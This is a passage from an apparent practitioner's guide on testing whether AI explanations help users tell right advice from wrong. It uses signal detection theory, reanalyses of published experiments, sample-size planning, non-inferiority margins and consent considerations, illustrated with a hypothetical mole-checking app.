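In the mole example, the explanation raised accuracy by four points. People followed 89% of the right labels, up from 81%, but they also followed 80% of the wrong ones, up from 70%. It isn't obvious from these figures alone whether they became better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

Signal detection theory can measure how well people tell right AI advice from wrong advice, separately from how readily they follow it. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. An operator who reports every flicker never misses a plane but raises many false alarms, so the number of planes reported is a poor measure of skill. The theory uses both hits and false alarms to estimate how well the operator can tell planes from noise. When people use AI advice, following right advice is a hit and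 following wrong advice is a false alarm.

The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the user as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. The user follows any advice that passes a personal threshold. If the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong, two numbers describe the user:

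- d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. It measures discernment.
- c, the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures readiness to accept, and a negative value means that the user leans towards following advice.

Let H be the share of right advice that people follow and F the share of wrong advice. Then

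d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2.

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1, and most spreadsheets can calculate it. Someone who follows 84% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong advice has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. Someone who follows 84% of both can't tell right advice from wrong but follows most of it, and so has a d′ of 0 and a criterion of −1.

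| Mole example | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 81% | 70% | 0.36 | −0.71 |
| With explanation | 89% | 80% | 0.37 | −1.03 |

Discernment hardly changed. The explanation made people more willing to follow the app, which raised their accuracy because the app was right more often than they were.

These numbers assume that the two curves have the same shape, which may not be true. A participant who follows every wrong label also has a false-alarm rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. This happens often when each person sees only a few wrong labels. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count and one case to each total before calculating the shares. Researchers can also pool everyone's answers, as in the calculations below, but pooling tends to understate discernment when some people accept advice much more readily than others.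 d′ also doesn't measure how well people could have done with the information they had. The developer needs the rational benchmark for that.

### A higher score without better discernment

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is a real example of a score rising this way. Its main outcome was "appropriate reliance", which the researchers defined as the share of final decisions that were correct. One group of 60 people saw only the AI's overall verdict on whether a price was reasonable. Another 60 also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second.

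| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The difference in d′ is small and could easily be due to chance (the rough 95% interval is −0.2 to 0.3). If d′ had stayed at 0.31 and only the criterion had changed, the share of correct decisions would still have risen to about 65.7%. Greater readiness to accept advice therefore accounts for about four of the five percentage points gained. Anyone who had followed all the advice would have scored 75%, higher than either group's score.

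Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different method. They plotted how often each group followed right advice against how often it rejected wrong advice. The groups differed almost exactly as they would have if the second had simply agreed with the AI more often. The second group rejected 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8% in the first, but a developer who read only that appropriate reliance had improved would probably assume that people had become better at catching errors.

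In the same experiment, explanations significantly increased how often people across all four groups followed right advice (from 69.9% to 74.6%), but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice (40.0% and 37.7%). The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the experiment was much better at detecting changes on right advice. The researchers found no significant difference when they tested directly whether explanations affected the two kinds of cases differently.

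### Did only two-sided explanations improve discernment?

Palod and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two-sided explanation is "the only condition that genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish" right answers from wrong ones. Their published figures are enough to test this.

They report accuracy and recall, which is the share of right answers that participants accepted. Half of the AI's answers were right and half were wrong. If R is recall and W is the share of wrong answers accepted, accuracy is therefore the average of R and 1 − W, and

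W = 1 + R − 2 × accuracy.

For participants who saw only the answer, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, so they accepted about 53% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives the rates for the other groups.

| What participants saw | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
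| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided rationale | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Discernment was about as good with reasoning traces as with two-sided explanations, and better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues also report directly how often people accepted wrong answers, in a table with slightly different figures. Using those figures, d′ is 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided explanations, and the five groups rank in the same order.

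In support of their claim, Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. But in their table, the summary group did too. It accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, while the answer-only group accepted 60.4% and 54.2%.

Palod and colleagues' statistical tests don't support the claim that reasoning traces don't help, because every test compares another group with the two-sided group. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower with the answer alone than with a two-sided explanation, a significant difference. With a reasoning trace, the odds were almost identical to those with a two-sided explanation (a ratio of 1.01). Palod and colleagues never compare traces with the answer alone, which is the test their claim needs. Since traces and two-sided explanations gave the same accuracy,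 that test would have shown a gap of about the same size as the one between two-sided explanations and the answer alone.

Even the benefit of two-sided explanations is uncertain. Each group had only 25 participants, so every acceptance rate in the table is based on about 100 judgments. A rough 95% interval for the gain in d′ over the answer alone runs from −0.2 to 0.8 for two-sided explanations and from −0.1 to 0.9 for traces. In the paper's own simple comparison of accuracy, two-sided explanations scored 7.3 points higher than the answer alone, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either kind of explanation improved discernment, and it doesn't support the claim that only one of them did.

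Palod and colleagues also suggest that two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident they can solve a problem. This holds for problems that participants thought they might solve with more time. But on problems they said they could not solve at all, they correctly judged 58.9% of answers with a trace, 56.7% with a two-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone.

The explanations differed most clearly in how readily people accepted answers. The criterion was about −0.4 for traces and one-sided rationales, compared with −0.2 for two-sided explanations and for the answer alone. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided rationale as with a two-sided explanation, a significant difference. The odds were also higher with traces than with two-sided explanations, but that difference could be due to chance.

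If these rates are roughly right, the better choice between traces and two-sided explanations depends on the product. People in the experiment were 60.4% accurate with either one, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. But if rejecting a right answer does 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does 5, the total harm per 100 answers is 150 units with traces and 133 with two-sided explanations. If both mistakes are equally harmful but the AI is right 90% of the time, and people behave as they did in the experiment, they would make about 27 mistakes per 100 answers with traces and 34 with two-sided explanations.

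## Choosing participants, sample size and setting

Palod and colleagues' results were uncertain partly because each group had only 25 people. More participants would have narrowed the intervals but not made the exam problems more like the decisions people make with a real product. A developer has to pay for both a larger sample and a more realistic task from one budget, and the people most like the real users are often the hardest to recruit.

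### Matching participants to users

The mole app's users have no medical training, so its developer can recruit lay people online. The developer of a tool for radiologists needs to recruit radiologists, because lay people's results may not predict theirs. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice hurt lay people much more than it hurt physicians, though the two groups did different tasks.

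Knowing how well users perform without AI isn't enough either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses, with an algorithm's help, judged whether patients were emergencies. Nurses working alone easily handled routine cases that the algorithm got wrong, but when they saw its misleading predictions, they consistently misjudged those same cases. Anyone who had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have expected them to correct each other.

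The stakes of real use are hard to reproduce in a study. Someone judging a stranger's mole has no reason to fear having cancer, and that fear might make a person read the explanation more carefully or seize on any reassurance in it. The developer can get closer to real conditions by recruiting people who are unsure about a mole of their own.

Workload matters too. An app user judges one mole at home, while a radiologist may read dozens of scans in a shift. A heavy workload can make people less likely to accept software's suggestions. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a study of managers at the fashion retailer Zara who used a software tool to set prices. Most were more likely to depart from its advice when they had too many recommendations to check. A test for busy professionals should therefore give them a realistic number of cases and amount of time.

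Online participants may also show the photograph to their own chatbot, which would give the advice-only group an explanation. The developer can ask about this at the end and promise that an honest answer won't affect anyone's pay.

### Paying for good decisions

A bonus gives participants a reason to care about the answer if it rewards the decisions that the developer considers good. On the page that defines the mole decision, leaving a melanoma alone counts as 20 times as bad as seeing a doctor. For a test with 12 moles, two of them melanomas, each person could start with a bonus of $5, lose 10 cents for every mole they would show a doctor and lose $2 for every melanoma they would leave alone. Participants would then keep more money on average by choosing to see a doctor whenever the risk is above 5%, as in the definition. Someone who got every mole wrong would lose the whole bonus, and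 someone who sent all 12 to a doctor would keep $3.80.

A bonus for right answers gives people less reason to check an AI's output when errors are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that organisations may have more trouble motivating people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable. If a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in six, a check that always exposes the error is worth about eight cents. If the AI is wrong one time in 100, the same check is worth half a cent. Participants in a test with many wrong labels therefore have more reason to check than the product's users, so the test may overstate how carefully users will check.

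Pay can also affect whether people look at an explanation. The loan officers in Chan's experiment avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. A bank should pay its test participants the way it pays its own loan officers, because a mismatch in repayment bonuses would distort the result.

### Practice and feedback

Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that explanations may help only people who learn from feedback, so a test should give participants as much feedback as the product gives users. Participants testing a coding assistant should be able to run the program, as users can, but those testing the mole app shouldn't learn the diagnosis after each mole, because users won't.

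All participants need some practice, or their first few answers will partly measure how quickly they learn to use the interface. The developer can let them practise without the AI, so that they learn the task before they see any advice or explanations.

A single session can't show how people will behave after seeing hundreds of explanations. They may learn to spot the bad ones, or they may stop reading explanations, and their own skill may decline. In *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, Cramer describes as troubling the results of MIT research into how relying on AI to identify fake news affects people's ability to do it alone. For a product that people use every day, the developer could invite some participants back after a few weeks and have them do some cases without the AI.

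### How many people the test needs

The main danger with the mole app's written rationale is that people will follow wrong labels more often. Suppose that 50% of people follow a wrong label when they see it alone, and that the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

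where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rationale has no effect, counting errors in both directions. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, n is about 1,560.

These are decisions about wrong labels only, and one person can make several. But someone who follows one wrong label is more likely to follow the next, so a second answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from someone new. If each person sees m wrong labels and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the number of people needed in each group is

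n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m.

The next table uses a correlation of 0.2 and rounds to the nearest ten.

| Wrong labels per person | People per group to detect a rise from 50% to 55% | To 60% | To 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 380 | 90 |
| 2 | 940 | 230 | 50 |
| 6 | 520 | 130 | 30 |

Showing each person six wrong labels instead of two reduces the number of people needed by about 420 per group. But in a set of 12 moles, half the labels would then be wrong, which would probably make participants too suspicious. Keeping the errors at one in six would take 36 moles per person, and people would get tired or bored. The reduction also has a limit: with a correlation of 0.2, the developer would still need about 310 people in each group even if each person saw an unlimited number of wrong labels.

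By the same calculation, the experiment by Palod and colleagues, which showed each person four wrong answers, had 80% power to detect only rises of about 24 points or more. Such a small experiment can easily miss a serious harm. If a test showed two wrong labels to each of 100 people per group and found no difference, the 95% interval would still include a rise of almost 11 points. With 940 people per group, it would include a rise of about 3.5 points.

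The larger test is affordable with lay participants. Two groups of 940, paid $15 an hour for 15 minutes plus an average bonus of $4, would cost about $14,600. A developer of a tool for specialists such as radiologists is unlikely to recruit 1,880 of them, but can have each one judge more cases or work both with and without explanations. Even so, the test may be able to detect only large effects.

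The developer should also draw each person's cases at random from a large set. If all 1,880 people saw the same two mislabeled moles, the developer would learn little about other moles.

### Registering the analysis and testing subgroups

Before collecting data, the developer should register the analysis by depositing a dated plan that nobody can change unnoticed. The plan lists the main outcome, the comparison, the number of participants and the rules for excluding anyone. Without it, a team that wants to launch a feature can keep analyzing different outcomes until one looks good.

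The plan should also say when recruitment stops. If the developer checks the result five times during the test and stops as soon as it is significant, an explanation with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Rules for excluding people can also bias the result. Dropping everyone who skipped the explanation would remove careless people from only one group, because the advice-only group has no explanation to skip.

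An explanation may help some users and harm others. According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that people differ in how they take in information from AI. Some have a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy analytical thinking, while others would rather do less of it. The mole app's developer might also want separate results for people with darker skin or people who have had skin cancer.

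Each extra subgroup adds another chance of a false positive. If an explanation has no effect on anyone, ten independent subgroup tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The developer should therefore name one or two subgroups in the plan and treat any others as ideas for another experiment.

Finding a significant effect in one subgroup but not in another also doesn't show that the effect differs between them. The developer has to test the difference itself. Splitting the sample in half doubles the variance of each estimated effect, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles it again. Detecting a five-point difference in effect between two equal subgroups therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect overall, or about 3,700 per group in the test with two wrong labels.

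### Can language models stand in for participants?

Simulated participants would remove most of this expense. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five published human experiments to 14 models that can process text and images, to test whether each model would rank the explanations in the same order as people had. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

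| What the original experiment measured | Average correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Stated interest in seeing a recommended film | 0.76 |
| How well explanations taught people to make predictions | 0.71 |
| Accuracy with AI advice | 0.67 |
| How much a user improved a model by editing its training data | 0.57 |
| Willingness to act on advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

The overall correlation averaged 0.65 and was positive for every model. In the teaching task, people had learned most from counterfactual explanations, less from causal ones and least with no explanation. Eight of the 14 models reproduced this order.

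The results are weaker for the question a developer most needs to answer. In the experiment on AI advice, people did best when the AI showed similar cases, worse without AI, and worst when the AI highlighted important features. Nine of the 14 models scored a correlation of exactly 0.5, which with three conditions means they put two adjacent conditions in the wrong order. Each of these models was wrong about whether one of the two kinds of explained advice was better or worse than no AI. No group received advice without an explanation, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model could predict the effect of an explanation.

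A second version of that experiment used short biographies. The models did so well without help that the advice could do little to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues reported this version separately and left it out of the average. This problem will probably become more common as models improve, since a model that can already diagnose the mole doesn't need to rely on the app.

Kenny and colleagues compare the models to badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. Comparisons between very different kinds of explanation may meet this condition. But Haag found that explained advice and advice alone usually lead to similar accuracy, so a small error could reverse their order. About 100 runs were usually enough to settle a model's own ranking, but a stable ranking can still differ from the human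 one, so running the model more often doesn't help with this.

Simulated participants are useful for finding bad designs cheaply. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used language models as judges to test well-written explanations of forecasts on five tasks. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on four of them, and on the fifth, accuracy fell from 30% to 15%. A placebo text also raised the judges' confidence, which suggests that the presence of text mattered more than its content. A developer who got this result would have good reason to rewrite the explanation before paying human participants to read it.

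However, a good result from simulated participants doesn't justify launching the explanation. Kenny and colleagues say their method should complement user tests, not replace them, and *Quality Without Usefulness* also calls for human validation. The mole app's developer could use models to narrow ten drafts of the rationale to two, then test those two on people.

### Written rationales in a startup competition

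Two experiments with companies' own tasks show how explanations can affect decisions at work. The first took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for startups with a social purpose. Its staff had more applications than they could easily read and wanted help with the first round, which removes about half.

In the first version of the study *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 228 people screened 48 real applications to a health competition and made 3,002 decisions in all. Of the participants, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students and recent graduates. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing 20 applications and rejecting 28. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

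| What screeners saw | Agreed when GPT-4 said pass | Agreed when GPT-4 said reject | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 38% | 54% |
| Recommendation only | 88% | About 60% | 73% |
| Recommendation and rationale | 88% | About 65% | 75% |

The rationales did not change how often people accepted a pass, but they slightly increased how often people accepted a rejection. The increase came from subjective criteria, such as whether an application was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. On those criteria, people followed the recommendation 12 points more often when they saw a rationale.

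These figures measure compliance, which is good only if the recommendations are good. Later versions of the study therefore compared the decisions with ratings from a panel of experts. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that AI recommendations improved screening, with or without rationales, and that adding rationales did not improve quality further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the latest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because people who saw rationales rejected more applications that the experts would have passed.

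Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives the override rates in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from his business school. When GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejecting an application, people overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw a rationale. The mole app's developer fears this harm, and here it occurred with real applications.

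The size of the effect is less certain than the total of 3,002 decisions might suggest, because the fall from 80% to 40% depends on a small set of cases. GPT-4 rejected only 28 applications, and the experts disagreed with only some of those rejections. The experts' ratings are also a proxy for the startups' success, which nobody yet knows.

The working conditions may have encouraged people to defer. The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each application, and participants received $15 to $20 or course credit regardless of their accuracy. But staff with thousands of applications to read are also short of time. The students are less like the organisation's usual screeners, although the first version found similar effects among experts and non-experts.

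### Why staff overrode an algorithm they understood

The other experiment found that employees followed advice less when they could see how the software had reached it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied staff who decided how many products to send to each of a fashion company's stores. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

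For half the decisions, staff got recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Staff could understand how the rule worked but not how the model did, yet they accepted more of the model's recommendations and did better with it. When they overrode the rule, stores ran out of stock more often and earned less.

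DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees to find out why. When the simple rule gave a surprising number, staff looked for the cause and usually thought they had found one. An allocator who knows the number comes from three weeks of sales can easily think of a reason those weeks were unusual and correct for it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because people believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. With the machine learning model, staff had nothing to correct. They were also reassured because they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

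This test did not isolate the effect of explanations, because the two models also differed in their data and methods, and colleagues' involvement gave staff another reason to trust the complex one. The researchers describe the models as performing similarly, but the other differences remain. A cleaner experiment would give all staff the recommendations of one model and show its workings to a random half of them.

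Still, the allocators made the opposite mistake to the screeners at MIT Solve. Seeing the rule gave the allocators material for their own arguments, and they deferred too seldom, whereas the screeners deferred too often to a written rationale that gave them a finished argument. A developer who had read only one of these studies would probably have guarded against the wrong mistake in the other setting.

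### Testing an explanation in a live product

A company that already has users can show the explanation to a random half of them and compare what the two halves do. This provides realistic participants and helps guard against overestimating the explanation's effect. Many interventions that look promising at first have much smaller effects at scale. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using 123 randomised trials of nudges (small changes meant to influence people's choices). The effects vary partly because of how motivated people were to begin with, so volunteers who have agreed to read explanations carefully may be a poor guide to customers who haven't.

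YouTube Music has run live tests of this kind. Steele (2026), in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, describes a system in which a language model selects unfamiliar artists for each listener and writes a reason for each choice in advance. Together, the selections and reasons increased both exploration and overall engagement. But the gain may come from better choices of artist, so a company can't attribute it to the reasons. Engagement also measures only listening, which is a reasonable goal for music, but engagement would be a poor goal for medical advice.

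The company should assign each user to one version for the whole study, because someone who sees explanations on Monday may still remember them on Tuesday. Where users work together, as in a hospital, assigning each ward to a single version is safer, since colleagues talk to one another. Patients or staff on the same ward tend to resemble each other, so the sample has to be larger, just as it does when one person gives several answers.

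The comparison should include everyone in each group, even those who never open the explanation, because people who choose to open it may already be more careful. But including everyone dilutes the effect. If one user in five opens the explanation, and it makes those users follow wrong advice five percentage points more often, the average rise is only one point. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 decisions about wrong advice in each group. The developer of a popular chatbot could collect these quickly if it had a way to tell which advice was wrong.

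### When outcomes arrive late or never

The mole app's developer may wait months for a diagnosis, and will never get one for most users who don't see a doctor. Missing diagnoses can make a harmful explanation look helpful. The table gives invented results for two groups of 10,000 users. The app has told all of them that their mole is harmless.

| | Label only | With written rationale |
|---|---|---|
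| Users with a melanoma | 100 | 100 |
| Users who see a doctor | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Melanomas that doctors find | 40 | 25 |
| Melanomas found per 100 visits | 2 | 2.5 |
| Melanomas that nobody finds | 60 | 75 |

With the rationale, 15 more people have an undetected melanoma. The developer cannot observe the first row or the last. Judged by the visits alone, the rationale seems to have helped, because it halved the number of visits and a larger share of them found a cancer.

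Because users are assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of melanomas. The developer should therefore count the melanomas found per user, not per visit. The fall from 40 to 25 then shows up as a warning, although even with 20,000 users a difference of this size would fall just short of statistical significance.

A better design would have dermatologists examine every photograph in the trial within a few days. The developer would record whether each user had booked an appointment, then pass on the dermatologist's opinion. Even users who hadn't booked would then have a dermatologist's opinion and a chance to get treatment. Dermatologists also make mistakes with photographs, but they would make them in both groups.

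Banks have a similar but harder problem, because they can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They can measure how often loan officers follow the score and how often approved loans are repaid, but changes in who gets a loan will affect the repayment rate.

### Consent and debriefing

A test of overreliance has to include wrong advice, and telling participants which advice is wrong would defeat the purpose of the test. Researchers can still be honest by stating in the consent form that the AI makes mistakes, that some of its explanations may be misleading, and that participants will get the correct answers at the end. If participants can lose a bonus by following bad advice, their basic pay should be fair without the bonus.

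Participants who judge strangers' moles can leave with false beliefs, even though they can't delay their own treatment. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a misinformation effect of explanations when people work with AI. Someone who has read several persuasive texts about symmetry might later ignore a symmetrical melanoma on their own arm. The debriefing should therefore correct each wrong label and explain what was wrong with the reason given for it. Participants who leave early should see it too.

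In a live product, users make real decisions, so wrong advice can harm them. The developer should never add wrong advice on purpose, and doesn't need to, because the product already makes enough mistakes to study. For a medical app, users should give explicit consent, an independent ethics committee should review the plan, and someone outside the product team should be able to stop the trial if one group is doing worse.

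Companies have sometimes relied on their terms of service instead of asking users for consent. In 2012, Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw for a week to learn whether this affected what they wrote. When the results appeared in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked them, and the journal published a statement of concern about consent.

Asking users to consent to every test would be excessive. A music service that tests two ways of explaining a song exposes listeners to no more risk than if it chose one without testing. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Applied to explanations, that objection would favour giving an untested explanation to all users over giving it to half and finding out whether it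 works.

Some people, such as applicants refused by a bank, have a right to an explanation, so an experiment can't assign them to a group that gets none. The bank can instead write two accurate versions of the refusal letter, send each to a random half of these applicants, and compare how many people in each half find a mistake in their records.

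## Deciding whether to show, change or withhold the explanation

Xu and colleagues' results for lay people could support either launching the mole app's written explanation or dropping it. Compared with the label alone, the explanation raised overall accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but it also led people to follow wrong labels more often. A team that has spent months building the feature will probably give more weight to the gain in accuracy, so the developer should write down before the test which results would lead to which decision.

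### A rule written before the data arrive

The rule has to state the smallest benefit that would justify showing the explanation, the harm that would rule it out, and what to do if the results are inconclusive on both. For the mole app, the rule might look like this, with harm measured in the units from the page that defines the decision.

| Result of the test | Decision |
|---|---|
| Users follow wrong labels at most five points more often, and total harm falls by at least two units per 100 moles | Show the explanation |
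| Users follow wrong labels at most five points more often, but total harm falls by less than two units | Leave the explanation out |
| Users follow wrong labels more than five points more often | Withhold the explanation, change it and test the new version |
| The test is too imprecise to tell | Keep showing the label alone, and run one larger test |

A developer may reasonably show an explanation that doesn't improve anyone's decisions, as long as users want to understand the output and the explanation does no serious harm.

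Small tests often give imprecise results, so the developer needs a default for those cases. The mole app should default to showing the label alone, because its users could come to serious harm without noticing. A music service can keep showing its reasons while it collects more data. The plan should also set the size of the larger test.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean harmless

When a difference is not statistically significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, notes that smaller studies are more likely to produce a non-significant result, even though having fewer participants doesn't make the two treatments more alike. A developer who treated "no significant difference" as a pass could approve almost any explanation by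 testing it on 20 people.

Medical researchers deal with this problem through non-inferiority trials. They choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain that such trials suit treatments that may have advantages other than being more effective. An explanation that users value for its own sake is similar.

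One such trial, CAP-IT, tested lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. According to *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), the trial's margin was eight percentage points. The main result was a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so even the worst plausible result was well within the margin.

The next table applies a five-point margin to invented results for the mole app. Each person sees two wrong labels, and people who see only the label follow half of the wrong ones.

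| People per group | Rise in wrong labels followed | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 points | −10.7 to 10.7 | No | Can't tell |
| 940 | 0 points | −3.5 to 3.5 | No | Yes |
| 3,760 | 3 points | 1.2 to 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 940 | 9 points | 5.5 to 12.5 | Yes | No |

The tests with 100 and 940 people per group both found no difference, but only the larger one gives the developer a good reason to think the explanation is safe enough. With 3,760 people per group, the developer would know that the explanation makes users follow wrong labels more often, but that the increase is small enough to accept under the rule.

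A stricter margin requires a larger test. If the explanation has no effect on wrong labels, a test with 940 people per group has about an 80% chance of meeting a five-point margin. For the same chance of meeting a three-point margin, it would need about 2,600 per group.

The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because a slightly different margin can reverse the verdict. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether the value job seekers place on an explanation depends on how often the hiring system makes mistakes. The estimated change was 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −1.1 to 3.0. The interval fell within the registered margin of five points, so the change counted as negligible. It would not have counted as negligible under a three-point margin, because the upper limit was 3.04 before rounding.

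*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on what matters in practice instead of picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action is much worse than a review.

Researchers also have to keep to the margin they chose. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* describes a 2021 trial whose researchers declared the drug bisoprolol non-inferior to a placebo. The margin was a loss of 1.38, but the published interval, which may contain a misprint, extended to a loss of 1.67. A chart of the interval beside the margin would have made the problem obvious, but fewer than a quarter of the reviewed studies included one.

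### Applying the rule to the mole experiment

Xu's written explanations gained 4.8 points on right labels and lost 6.5 on wrong ones, so they break even at an AI accuracy of about 58% if all errors cost the same. The developer can also hold accuracy at the actual 83.3% and ask how much worse an error would have to be when the AI is wrong. The gain disappears when such an error costs

(0.833 × 4.8) ÷ (0.167 × 6.5) ≈ 3.7

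times as much as an error that the explanation prevents when the AI is right.

Whether the real ratio is above 3.7 depends on which mistakes the app makes. Suppose it labels 120 moles, 12 of them melanomas, and gets 20 wrong. On the scale used earlier, leaving a melanoma alone is 19 units worse than seeing a doctor, and an unnecessary visit is one unit worse than no visit.

| Melanomas the app calls harmless | Average cost of following a wrong label | Average cost of rejecting a right label | Ratio |
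|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 of 12 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 8 of 12 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The app is equally accurate in all three rows, but the explanation does more harm than good only in the last one. This calculation assumes that the explanation is equally persuasive for melanomas and harmless moles, which a real test would have to check.

The effects themselves are also very uncertain. Xu and colleagues give these estimates of the written explanation's effect after adjusting for differences between participants.

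| Cases | Effect compared with the label alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +5.1 points | −2.4 to 12.6 |
| AI wrong | −6.2 points | −13.7 to 1.3 |
| All cases | +2.9 points | −0.6 to 6.4 |

The supplement prints the last interval's lower limit without a minus sign, but the reported p-value of 0.102 means the interval must include zero, as the other two do. Only the contrast between right and wrong labels is statistically significant (p = 0.032), so the evidence that the explanation's effect differs between them is stronger than the evidence for either effect alone.

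With only two possible answers, people who lose accuracy on wrong labels are following those labels more often. Under the five-point rule, the result is inconclusive because the loss could be as large as 13.7 points. A developer looking only for a significant loss would find none and might launch the explanation. A 13.7-point loss would lower the break-even cost ratio to about 1.9, assuming the gain on right labels was 5.1 points. If the explanation brought no gain on right labels, it would do harm at any ratio. The developer should show only the label for now and run a larger test, since Xu's 623 participants came to only about 155 per display.

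### Making users think before they follow

A developer whose explanation fails can change how users reach it. One option is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

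When the AI was wrong, people who saw everything immediately chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, and those with a forcing design did so 48% of the time. But the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often overall (56% and 57%), so forcing must also have made people reject some right suggestions. The published averages imply that people followed about 72% of right suggestions when they saw everything immediately and 67% with forcing. Accepting that loss makes sense if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

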